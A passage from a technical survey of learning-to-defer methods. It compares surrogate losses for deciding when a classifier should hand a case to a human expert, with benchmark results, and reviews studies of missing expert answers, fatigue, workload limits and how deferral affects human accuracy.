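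The recommended recipe corrects some of this by tuning a second number, the margin by which $g_\perp$ must exceed the class scores before the system defers. The system first trains with $\alpha=1$ on most of the data, say 80%. It then continues training on the rest with various values of $\alpha$, and the margin for each value is chosen on validation data. At $\alpha=0.5$, the minimiser in the X-ray example defers both kinds of case, but by a margin of 0.44 on the common ones and 0.85 on the rare ones. Requiring a margin of 0.6 restores the right decisions. At $\alpha=0$, the system in the two-group example fits the right group but still defers it. Requiring a larger margin corrects this and brings the team to 98%.

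### Photographs, X-rays and tweets

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10. The simulated human was right 94% of the time on the first $k$ classes and guessed on the others. The classifier alone reached 79.28% accuracy. The table compares the extra-class loss at $\alpha=1$ with the confidence method. Its first column of figures follows from how the human was simulated.

| $k$ | Human alone | Extra-class loss | Confidence method | Coverage, extra-class | Coverage, confidence |
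|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 78.67% | 78.48% | 89% | 99% |
| 50 | 48% | 83.80% | 81.92% | 75% | 87% |
| 70 | 66% | 87.58% | 85.15% | 62% | 80% |
| 90 | 85% | 91.81% | 90.31% | 52% | 72% |
| 100 | 94% | 94.59% | 94.74% | 49% | 63% |

For $k$ from 30 to 90, the extra-class loss was more accurate than the confidence method by about 1.6 points on average. It also deferred to the human much more often, on 25% of the images at $k=50$ compared with 13% for the confidence method, so a hospital paying for each reading might prefer the less accurate system. At $k=10$ both methods did slightly worse than the classifier alone, which suggests that learning when to defer lowers accuracy if the human is seldom useful.

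On the CheXpert X-rays, the task was to detect five conditions, measured by the AUC of the whole system. When the simulated radiologist was always right on patients with support devices and right 70% of the time on the others, the replacement loss's best AUC over all levels of coverage was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the confidence method's, depending on the condition. When the radiologist was right 70% of the time on everyone, the advantage was at most 0.010. So most of the gain came from learning where the human is better. However, Mozannar and Sontag chose $\alpha$ separately for each condition to maximise the AUC on validation data, and the confidence method had no equivalent tuning. When they hid the left part of every X-ray from the model, all the methods got worse, but the gap between them remained.

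The hate-speech results are less favourable. The table compares discrimination, again measured as the gap in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets.

| Simulated human | Human | Classifier alone | Confidence method | Extra-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both groups | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Less accurate on African-American English | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
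| Less accurate on other tweets | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

With the extra-class loss, the team of classifier and human was more discriminatory than either member for two of the three humans, and at least as discriminatory as the classifier for the third. A more accurate team can be more discriminatory even if deferring reduces false positives for everyone. For example, if the false positive rate falls from 50% to 40% on harmless tweets in African-American English and from 30% to 7% on other harmless tweets, the gap grows from 20 to 33 percentage points. Nothing in the loss prevents this, but one could add a fairness term on the team's final decisions, like that of Madras and colleagues.

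### Human accuracy above 100%

A doctor may want to know how likely the human is to be right, and not just whether the system defers. Since the minimiser has $\pi=b/(1+b)$, the natural estimate is

$$\hat b=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This exceeds 1 whenever $\pi$ is above one half, and nothing in the exponential formula keeps $\pi$ below that. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated a human who was right on 75% of images from five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of those from the other five. The trained system's estimate of the human's accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Even with those values capped at 100%, the estimates had a calibration error, or average gap between stated and actual frequency, of 7.58%.

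The minimiser would never do this, so the flaw doesn't contradict consistency. It occurs in networks that haven't reached the minimiser, and they may still defer correctly. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the minimiser's own output is odd too. When the human is always right and the classifier can only guess between two classes, the minimiser gives each class a share of 0.25 and "defer" a share of 0.5, though one might expect "defer" to get nearly all of it.

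Their remedy is a one-vs-all loss, which turns the problem into $K+1$ separate yes-or-no questions. With $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, the usual version is

$$-\log\sigma(g_y)-\sum_{k\ne y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_k)\big)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log\sigma(g_\perp)-\mathbb{1}[m\ne y]\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big).$$

Each output now estimates its own probability, so $\sigma(g_\perp)$ tends to $b$ and $\sigma(g_k)$ to $\eta_k$. On the rare X-rays, the outputs would be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The largest still gives the optimal decision, so this loss is consistent too.

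The calibration error fell to 3.01% in the same test. On HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 skin lesion images, the simulated human was a network that also saw the patients' details. The distance between the predicted and true distributions of its errors was 8.0 with the one-vs-all loss and 26.7 with the extra-class loss. Accuracy on lesions, galaxies and tweets was similar or better with the one-vs-all loss. However, Verma and Nalisnick kept $\alpha$ at 1, the only consistent value, and Mozannar and Sontag had done better by tuning it. The drawback of the one-vs-all loss is that the class estimates no longer have to sum to one.

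Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the fault to the symmetry of the extra-class loss, which handles "defer" exactly like a class, and not to the exponential formula. Their asymmetric version computes the class probabilities $p_k$ from the class scores alone. For the human's accuracy it uses

$$\hat b=\frac{\exp(g_\perp)}{\exp(g_\perp)+\sum_{k\ne k^*}\exp(g_k)},$$

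where $k^*$ is the class with the highest score. This can't exceed 1. It also has the same form as the top class's probability, with $\exp(g_\perp)$ in place of $\exp(g_{k^*})$, so $\hat b$ is larger than $p_{k^*}$ exactly when $g_\perp$ is larger than $g_{k^*}$. On the rare X-rays, exponentials of 0.7 and 0.3 for the classes and 2.7 for deferring give the correct estimates: $0.7/1.0=0.7$ and $2.7/3.0=0.9$. The class probabilities sum to one again, but the estimate of the human's accuracy depends on the class scores, so an error in either can disturb the other.

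### Underfitting

A consistent loss can still leave the classifier poorly trained. Narasimhan and colleagues raised this objection in 2022 for systems with a high penalty for deferring, and Mozannar and Sontag's cost-sensitive formula shows how the problem can arise. The formula weights each action by how far its cost falls below the highest cost. With a penalty of 0.2, deferring to a human who is wrong has the highest cost, 1.2, so even a wrong class, with a cost of 1, gets a weight of 0.2. If the human errs half the time, every class gets an extra weight of 0.1 on average.

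With ten classes and a certain label, the classifier's ideal probability for the correct class is $1.1/2.0=55\%$ instead of 100%. With a hundred classes it is $1.1/11=10\%$, and each wrong class gets about 1%. The correct class still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent, but the network has to learn much smaller differences between class probabilities from the same number of images. Post-hoc training, the proposed remedy, avoids this problem.

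This flattening doesn't occur with only one human and no penalty. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) confirms that underfitting with one human requires additional assumptions, but shows that it is inherent with several, because the loss adds up a reward for each of them. Suppose eight humans are each right 90% of the time on an image whose label is certain. The shares then have the denominator $1+8\times0.9=8.2$, which leaves 12.2% for the correct class and 11.0% for each human, so the right decision depends on a difference of about one percentage point.

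The number of correct humans also changes how much each case counts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* calculates that a case on which six of eight humans are right has seven times its normal influence on training, even though such cases tend to be easy. *When More Experts Hurt* proposes rewarding only the correct human who currently has the highest score. This caps a case's influence at twice the normal level, but training then lowers the scores of all the other correct humans. A human who gains an early lead can therefore keep it permanently, and a specialist who is the best choice on a few rare cases may never be consulted.

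### Either answer is enough

Unlike the mixture loss, the extra-class loss isn't realizable-consistent. On a case the human gets right, it rewards both a high share for the correct label and a high share for deferring. Since the two shares can't add up to more than one, the loss never falls below $2\log2\approx1.39$ on such a case, even for a perfect team. The loss also penalizes a poor classifier on cases the system will always defer. A classifier with little capacity may therefore do worse on the cases it has to decide, as in the two-group example.

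Mozannar and colleagues removed the double demand with their 2023 loss, RealizableSurrogate. It is the blended loss with a factor of 2, $-2\log(\tilde p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\pi)$. When the human is right, the loss goes to zero as the combined share of the correct label and deferring approaches one, so either alone can be enough. In the two-group example, the system can bring the loss on group A to zero by deferring, which leaves the classifier free to fit group B. The loss is realizable-consistent for the same reasons as the mixture loss.

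The resulting classifier can be bad at everything the human handles, so the tested version adds ordinary cross-entropy for the classifier. This also trains the classifier on the deferred cases, but the guarantee no longer holds.

For linear models, Mozannar and colleagues also offer a method that needs no surrogate. They write the number of training errors as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and solve it with a commercial solver. The error count includes the product of "the rejector keeps the case" and "the classifier is wrong", which is not linear. For 0-or-1 variables, that product equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$, where $t_i$ is 1 if the classifier errs on case $i$ and $r_i$ is 1 if the system defers it, and a linear program can handle this form. Limits on the share of deferrals, or equal error rates for two groups, can be added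 as constraints. On 1,000 noisy points where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, the classifier and rejector found by the solver had a test error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for RealizableSurrogate and 21.4% for the extra-class loss. The solver's running time limits the method to datasets of moderate size.

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that RealizableSurrogate is consistent, and they left finding a loss with both kinds of consistency as an open problem. If the human may know more than the image shows, the earlier calculation for the blended loss is a counterexample to RealizableSurrogate's consistency, because its minimiser doesn't defer to a human who is right 60% of the time even when the classifier can only guess.

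### A mixture loss with both guarantees

Mao, Mohri and Zhong solved this problem in 2024 with losses that have both properties, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* extended the work to several humans in 2025. With one human, the 2025 loss reduces to

$$L_{\text{lin}}=1-\tilde p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\pi.$$

For this case, both properties have short proofs. Averaged over labels and answers, the loss is

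$$1-\sum_k\eta_k\,\tilde p_k-b\,\pi.$$

The shares sum to one, so the average is smallest when the whole share goes to the largest of the numbers $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and $b$. This matches the optimal decision, so the loss is consistent.

The proof of realizable-consistency bounds the loss in cases the system gets wrong. In each such case, a wrong action has the largest share. At most two actions are right, the correct label and possibly deferring, and neither has a larger share than the wrong one, so together they have at most two thirds. The loss is therefore at least 1/3, and the system error is at most three times the average loss. Scaling up the scores of a perfect pair brings the average loss arbitrarily close to zero, so any pair within $\delta$ of the minimum has a system error of at most $3\delta$.

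Replacing $\tilde p_y$ with $(1-\pi)p_y$ reveals a familiar form:

$$L_{\text{lin}}=(1-\pi)\,(1-p_y)+\pi\,\mathbb{1}[m\ne y].$$

This loss replaces the cross-entropy in the multiclass mixture loss with $1-p_y$, the classifier's probability of a wrong answer. Both terms are now error rates, so entropy no longer distorts the comparison between classifier and expert. The mixture loss was therefore inconsistent because of the cross-entropy, not the weighted sum.

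The new form is hard to train for a different reason. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* shows that the total push towards the right actions is $S(1-S)$, where $S$ is their combined share. This push almost vanishes when $S$ is near zero, which is when the system is most wrong. For example, an untrained network with ten classes gives the correct label a share of 1/11, so if the human is wrong, the push is 0.08, compared with 0.91 under cross-entropy. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, the classifier trained with this loss was right on about 10% of the images, no better than guessing, and the system's accuracy was 70.3% regardless of the number of simulated humans. The system must have deferred almost every image, much as the one trained with the mixture loss apparently did on the same photographs in 2023.

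Another way to keep a mixture is to train it with expectation-maximisation, which Jordan and Jacobs used for the original mixture of experts. For deferral, the algorithm would compute the human's share $\rho$ of each case by Bayes' rule, train the gate towards $\rho$ and the classifier with weight $1-\rho$, and repeat. This still minimises the blended loss, so in the example above it would still overlook a human who is right 60% of the time.

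Nguyen and colleagues use expectation-maximisation in their Probabilistic Learning to Defer (2025). According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), they use it to train on data in which some human answers are missing, and they build limits on each person's workload into the procedure. Here the algorithm fills in the missing answers, whereas in the original mixture of experts it fills in which component produced the label. This description doesn't establish that the method is a mixture, because answers can be missing whether or not a model has a gate that blends its components.

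### Separate estimates again

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* attributes most of these defects to one choice, which is to make classes and humans compete for shares of the same total. Its decoupled surrogate gives them separate outputs. The classifier has ordinary probabilities $p_k$, and each of $J$ humans has an estimate $u_j$ between 0 and 1 of their chance of being right. With $t_j=1$ if human $j$ was right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

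$$-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the relative speed of learning. The system defers to the human with the highest $u_j$ if that exceeds the highest $p_k$. The minimiser estimates every probability correctly, and each correct human's score rises whatever the others do.

With one human, this is the confidence method that Raghu and colleagues used in 2019, except that both parts train at once and can share a network. Mozannar and Sontag had criticised that method because its classifier doesn't take the human into account, but that is now a design principle.

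In the CIFAR-10 test, the simulated humans were largely redundant, so adding more of them should have made little difference. The table shows the system's accuracy and, in the last column, the classifier's accuracy alone when the system has 32 humans.

| Loss | 8 humans | 16 humans | 32 humans | Classifier, 32 humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| No deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
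| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| Highest-scoring correct human only | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Extra-class | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% | 87.2% |
| Linear | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% |

Only the decoupled loss beat a classifier that never defers, by about one point. With eight humans, the extra-class system's classifier was right on 90.2% of images, but the system as a whole was right on only 81.5%. Bad deferrals caused that drop of about nine points, so classifier underfitting can't be the main cause of the system's low accuracy.

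The other tests had similar results. In a synthetic problem with a rare specialist, the decoupled system sent the specialist's cases to the specialist with probability 0.994, while the system trained with the loss that rewards only the highest-scoring human never did. On Covertype, which uses a table of measurements to predict forest type, five other trained models took the place of humans. The decoupled system reached 93.4%, the classifier alone reached 92.9%, and systems trained with the other deferral losses did worse than the classifier.

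Separation may not explain the whole advantage. The one-vs-all loss also keeps its outputs separate, but its classifier got worse as the number of humans grew. Unlike the one-vs-all loss, the decoupled loss divides the humans' terms by $J$. Without this division, 32 humans can dominate the training of a shared network. The comparison doesn't include a one-vs-all loss with the same division.

The theoretical guarantee has a similar limitation. It bounds the excess system error by a constant times the square root of the excess loss. The constant doesn't grow with the number of humans, $J$, if $\lambda$ is raised in proportion to $J$. With $\lambda=1$, however, the constant is $\sqrt{2J}$, only slightly smaller than the $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$ the paper gives for the extra-class loss. For 32 humans, the two constants are 8.0 and 8.1.

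Separation also has a clear drawback when there is a single human and a limited classifier. In the two-group example, the decoupled loss would fit group A and leave the team at 84%, like the confidence method, unless the shared network happened to help. The tests above involve at least five humans or models, so they don't cover this case. With one simulated human, the confidence method did worse than the extra-class loss on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although it used two networks there instead of one.

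### When the system also chooses what the human sees

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose a human and also decide which extra information (such as a laboratory test), if any, to buy for that person. The system decides before anyone sees the information. The paper proves that an obvious design can choose the wrong human. That design has one output for choosing the human and one per human for choosing the information, and it multiplies the two smooth losses.

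Suppose the first radiologist has an expected cost of 0.10 without the test and 0.90 with it, because the test is expensive and confusing. The second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The system should choose the first and skip the test. But with exponential losses, the lowest loss the information output can reach for costs $u$ and $v$ is $2\sqrt{uv}$. This is 0.60 for the first radiologist and 0.40 for the second, so the system chooses the second, at twice the expected cost. The first radiologist's loss is higher because it includes the cost of using the test, even though the system would never use the test with that radiologist. The entropy in the mixture loss caused a similar error, since it also depends on classes that the classifier would never predict.

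The result applies to products of losses, so it doesn't affect the decoupled surrogate, which adds its terms and compares probabilities only afterwards. The paper's remedy also estimates separate probabilities. It uses one human working without extra information as a reference, and the system learns how often each other option fails when the reference succeeds and when the reference fails. For example, if the reference fails on 20% of cases, and an option fails on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, the option's error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$.

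Treating every pair of human and information source as an additional class is consistent, but wasteful when most of the information is missing from the training data. If each training case includes only one of $K$ sources, chosen at random, the part of the estimate's variance that comes from the option's own errors is $K$ times as large as with complete data. The reference's result is available for every case, so the remedy can learn from all of them. When training included all the sources, the remedy had the lowest average loss at every price of information on two datasets, one of which was the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Montreuil and colleagues measured those losses on the same development data they used to choose the reference.

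## Does the setup hold up with real human experts?

The deferral rule depends on how likely the human is to be right on each kind of case. Existing methods learn this probability, $P(m=y\mid x)$, from recorded answers. They assume that the training cases come with the human's answers, that the human's skill stays the same once the system is in use, that the human has time for every deferred case, and that people answer a deferred case as they would have without the system. Researchers have developed methods for missing answers, changing skill and limited time, but have tested them mostly on simulated humans. Only experiments with people can show whether deferral changes their answers, and the results so far suggest that it can.

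### Missing human answers

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes online fraud detection, where a model screens thousands of purchases a day and human analysts review only a small share, such as the hardest 5%. The other purchases have no human answer $m$, and a company would have to pay analysts to review them just to produce training data.

One solution is to predict the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag did this when they had human answers for 5,000 training photographs but not for another 50,000. The human answers came from CIFAR-10H, which contains fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For the photographs without answers, a model only had to predict whether the human would be right, because the extra-class loss doesn't depend on which wrong label a human picks.

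The simulated human was right about 95% of the time overall, but it was right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Method | Team accuracy | Coverage | Classifier on kept cases | Human on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the missing answers, then train on everything | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | about 93% |
| Train on the 50,000, then learn to defer on the 5,000 | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | about 93% |
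| Confidence method | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | about 91% |

With every method, the human was less accurate on the deferred photographs than on photographs overall, presumably because many of the same photographs are hard for both people and networks. The best team still beat the human alone by about a percentage point, because its classifier kept only photographs it was very likely to classify correctly. The classifier in the confidence method kept far more photographs, and that team did no better than the human alone.

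This simulated human is an average of many people, so a rejector can learn from such data which pictures people tend to get wrong, but not which ones a particular person tends to get wrong.

Predicting human answers also requires the cases people answered to resemble the ones they didn't. They did here, since all the photographs came from CIFAR-10. Leitão and colleagues point out that they don't in fraud detection, where analysts see only the purchases the model is unsure about. A model trained on those answers has little basis for predicting how analysts would do on ordinary purchases. Any deferral system that is already running has the same problem, because it collects human answers only on the cases it defers. Sometimes the correct label $y$ is missing too. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

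When several people share the work, many methods need an answer from each of them on every training case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one answer per case. It trains a single model to predict, from the case and the analyst's identity, whether that analyst will be right. Answers from one analyst can then help the model make predictions about another who has answered few cases.

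### Humans the system has never met

A radiologist who joined the hospital yesterday has no recorded answers in the training data. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, treat each human as a random draw from a population and give the rejector information about who is on duty. If $e$ stands for that person, the optimal rule becomes

$$r^*(x,e)=1\;\text{ exactly when }\;P(m=y\mid x,e)\ge\max_k\eta_k(x).$$

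Suppose half of the radiologists are right on 95% of the rare X-rays and the other half on 60%, while the classifier is right on 70%. A system that uses only the radiologists' average accuracy defers on all of these X-rays and is right 77.5% of the time. If it used the accuracy of the radiologist on duty instead, it would defer only to the better half, leave the other X-rays to the classifier, and be right 82.5% of the time.

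The system learns what the new person is good at from a context set, a small number of cases with known labels that the person has already answered. One version of the method fine-tunes a model of a typical human on this set. Another uses a network to summarise the set, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. Tailor and colleagues tested both versions on everyday images, traffic signs and skin lesions, and report that both performed well even when the humans differed more from one another.

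A small context set can give a misleading picture of an expert's accuracy. An expert who is right on 80% of rare cases has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer out of ten right, and would then look worse than the classifier. Training on many similar experts helps the system estimate how reliable such a result is, but only if the new expert comes from the same population.

### Skill that changes during the day

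*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. Its own analysis of CIFAR-10H found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

The paper makes the deferral score depend on time but leaves the classifier's task unchanged. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a sequence of 50 images. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case, including whether the human got the last deferred case right. The comparison system uses the extra-class loss and does not account for time.

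| Annotator | Ignores time | Score for each position | Recurrent network | Gain of recurrent network on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 3.8 points (1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 1.8 points (0.5 to 3.3) |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 0.8 points (not significant) |

The three middle columns come from simulated humans whose accuracy rises and falls like the real annotator's. For the last column, the researchers replayed the 200 answers each annotator had given, in the original order. This is a more realistic test because real people find some images harder than others. However, the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the system was trained with information about when each person's accuracy would fall, and that pattern might be different on another day.

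Most of the gain came from this learned timetable. Withholding all feedback about the human's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the human departed from the usual pattern, raising accuracy by as much as 0.58 points when the human temporarily became less accurate.

The researchers also simulated a radiologist who tires over a working week. Taking time into account raised the team's average AUC on chest X-rays from 0.792 to 0.837, and from 0.774 to 0.807 with a second fatigue pattern based on emergency work. But the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so these gains are probably larger than a hospital would see. On tweets, with three invented patterns of drift, the recurrent network gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

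A system that has stopped deferring to a tired human gets no new answers from them, so it can't detect when they have recovered. The paper suggests occasionally deferring a case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning while in use, with experts whose skill and availability can change. In its hardest setting, an expert can drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing. One drawback of keeping a record of someone's recent errors is that an employer could use it to monitor staff.

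### How limited time changes the optimal rule

Suppose the human can take at most a share $q$ of all cases. Deferring an image raises the chance of a right answer by

$$\Delta(x)=P(m=y\mid x)-\max_k\eta_k(x).$$

The system should therefore defer the images with the largest gain first and continue until the human's time runs out. The optimal rule is to defer when $\Delta(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. If the human has enough time for every useful deferral, $\lambda$ is zero and the rule is the same as before. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is just high enough to keep the share of deferrals at $q$, and the system defers only some of the images whose gain equals $\lambda$. A limit on time thus has the same effect as the fixed penalty $c$ for each deferral, and the human's capacity determines the size of that penalty.

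In the X-ray example, the human is 20 percentage points more accurate than the classifier on the rare cases, which make up 40% of the total. If the human can read only 25% of the X-rays, all of them should be rare cases. The team is then right on $0.85+0.25\times0.20=90\%$ of the X-rays instead of 93%.

When several people share the work and each has limited time, giving each case to the best person available can lower overall accuracy. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each. Anna has a 95% chance of getting the first case right and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that gives each case in turn to the best person still available sends the first to Anna and the second to Ben, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Anna raises the average to 90%.

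Alves and colleagues avoid this mistake by assigning a whole batch of cases at once. A solver finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors without exceeding any person's limit. It applies the limits only when the system is in use, so a change of shifts doesn't require retraining. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts' simulated errors depended on many features of a case, which is more realistic than simulating a human who knows some classes and guesses the rest.

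They also argue against joint training in practice, because analysts are sometimes absent and a specialised classifier does badly without them.

A fixed quota ignores how busy the human is at the moment. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that passes doubtful questions to a queue of human experts. Let $a$ be the model's chance of being right, $n$ the number of questions already waiting and $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer. They prove that the system should defer exactly when

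$$c_e\,(1-a)>M_t(n).$$

The right side is the full cost of adding one more question to the queue at time $t$, including the review itself and the extra delay for everything that comes later.

For the last question of the day, their definitions lead to a simple formula. If reviewing is free, each waiting question costs $c_{\text{hold}}$ per time step, and the experts finish one question per step with probability $\mu$, then

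$$M(n)=c_{\text{hold}}\;\frac{n+1-\mu}{\mu}.$$

The table uses $c_e=1$, $c_{\text{hold}}=0.02$ and $\mu=0.5$. Saketos and colleagues assume the experts are always right. The last column extends the rule to a human who is right 90% of the time.

| Cases waiting | Cost of adding one | Defer if the model's accuracy is below | Same, if the human is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 98% | 88% |
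| 4 | 0.18 | 82% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 78% | 68% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 58% | 48% |

The classifier is right on 70% of rare X-rays, so with these costs the system would send one to the radiologist if four cases were waiting but not if five were.

The system must also learn $a$ while it runs, and it receives the right answer only for deferred questions. If it overestimated the model's accuracy, it might stop deferring, and the mistake would never be corrected. The proposed algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until it has collected enough expert answers. In a test on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but it was essential when they couldn't.

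### Do people answer deferred cases the same way?

If people's accuracy depends on the mix of cases they receive, we can't find the optimal rule by considering each case separately, because deferring one image could change their answers to others. In the X-ray example, the radiologist is right on 90% of the rare cases. If seeing only rare cases lowered that to 75%, the team would be no better than the radiologist working alone with the usual mix, and at 70% it would be no better than the classifier alone.

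In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mix of classes people see affects their answers. They asked 226 people online to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or non-smooth. The images were ones that a system trained with RealizableSurrogate had deferred. One group saw equal numbers of each class, one saw 90% smooth galaxies and one saw 90% non-smooth. All three groups got the same instructions, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

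| Accuracy on | Group with 90% smooth | Balanced group | Group with 90% non-smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth galaxies | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Non-smooth galaxies | 86% | about 78% | about 65% |
| All galaxies shown | 65% | 75% | 66% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the others.) People did worse on whichever class was common in their group. In the statistical model, the groups did not differ significantly overall, but the mix of classes had a highly significant effect on how well people did on each class.

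The figures imply that people in the first group answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, although 90% of their galaxies were smooth. They seem to have expected a more even mix. Pesenti and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because people in the two lopsided groups were more often wrong when they changed their answer after a long run of identical ones. The analysis was exploratory, and its result is the opposite of that in research on visual search, where people such as airport screeners tend to miss rare targets.

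Such lopsided sets can occur in practice. When the researchers made one galaxy class rare in the training data, that class made up about 90% of the deferred set for two of the three deferral methods, compared with 67% for the confidence method. In the chest X-ray data, only 3.21% of training images showed a pneumothorax, and the three methods deferred 38% to 48% of pneumothorax cases at 90% coverage. If pneumothorax was equally rare in the test images, only 12% to 16% of the images deferred to the radiologist would show one.

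The experiment compared different sets of deferred cases and had no group working without deferral. It therefore shows that the mix of cases affects people's answers, but not that deferral makes those answers worse than they would be with no system.

Other work is more encouraging. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that, in an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. According to Pesenti and colleagues, the experiment compared the delegated cases with randomly chosen ones. A good rejector picks cases that suit people, so people can be more accurate on delegated cases without answering any given case better than they otherwise would.

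People's accuracy also depends on what they are told about a deferred case. In experiments with conservation data, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people were significantly more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

### Deferral compared with a second opinion

One argument for deferral is that people can't over-rely on a suggestion they never see. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in the United States. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI, and for the other six, half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other half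 saw only the correct predictions, with a message that the AI deferred to them in place of the wrong ones.

The table covers only the predictions the AI withheld or, in the other groups, would have withheld. The researchers arranged for about 11% of these to be correct, to imitate an imperfect rejector.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
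| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated despite needing it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing a wrong prediction clearly hurt clinicians' decisions. Deferral removed the unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed as many necessary treatments as they did after a wrong prediction. Compared with cases without AI, deferral lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%, which wasn't statistically significant, and raised missed treatments from 31% to 42%, which was. The paper compares deferral and wrong predictions only with the cases without AI, not with each other, so deferral's five-point advantage in accuracy over a wrong prediction is uncertain.

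Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't such a sign. The AI still showed predictions for the patient's other conditions, which could have drawn their attention to those conditions instead. A system that handles only one question per case wouldn't have this second problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

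The study's design makes the comparison hard to apply to trained systems. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide when the AI should defer, which no rejector can do. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the differences. The analysis also covers almost only wrong predictions, so it leaves out the cases where a second opinion would have helped.

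### From recorded answers to real use

The studies differ in how much of a real person's behaviour they include.

| Study | Where the human answers came from | Did people respond to deferral? |
|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | Simulated fraud analysts | No |
| Saketos and colleagues | Experts assumed to be always right | No |
| *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, main tests | Simulated from patterns of fatigue or practice | No |
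| *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, replay | Annotators' recorded answers | No |
| Mozannar and Sontag, CIFAR-10H | Drawn from crowdworkers' recorded answers | No |
| Pesenti and colleagues | People answering during the experiment | Yes, to different mixes of cases |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians answering during the experiment | Yes, to a message that the AI deferred |

Recorded answers, including those from the volunteers and pathologists in Wilder and colleagues' tests, contain real human errors. But people gave these answers before any system had chosen their cases, so tests that use them can't detect the changes that Pesenti and Jabbour and their colleagues found.

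None of the studies in the table followed a trained rejector in routine work. The experiment with clinicians comes closest, because its participants treat such patients in their jobs and the researchers preregistered their analysis plan. However, no patient's care depended on the answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* calls for validation with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use. That validation would need a group that works without the system on the same kinds of cases, because a system in use records human answers only on the cases it defers.
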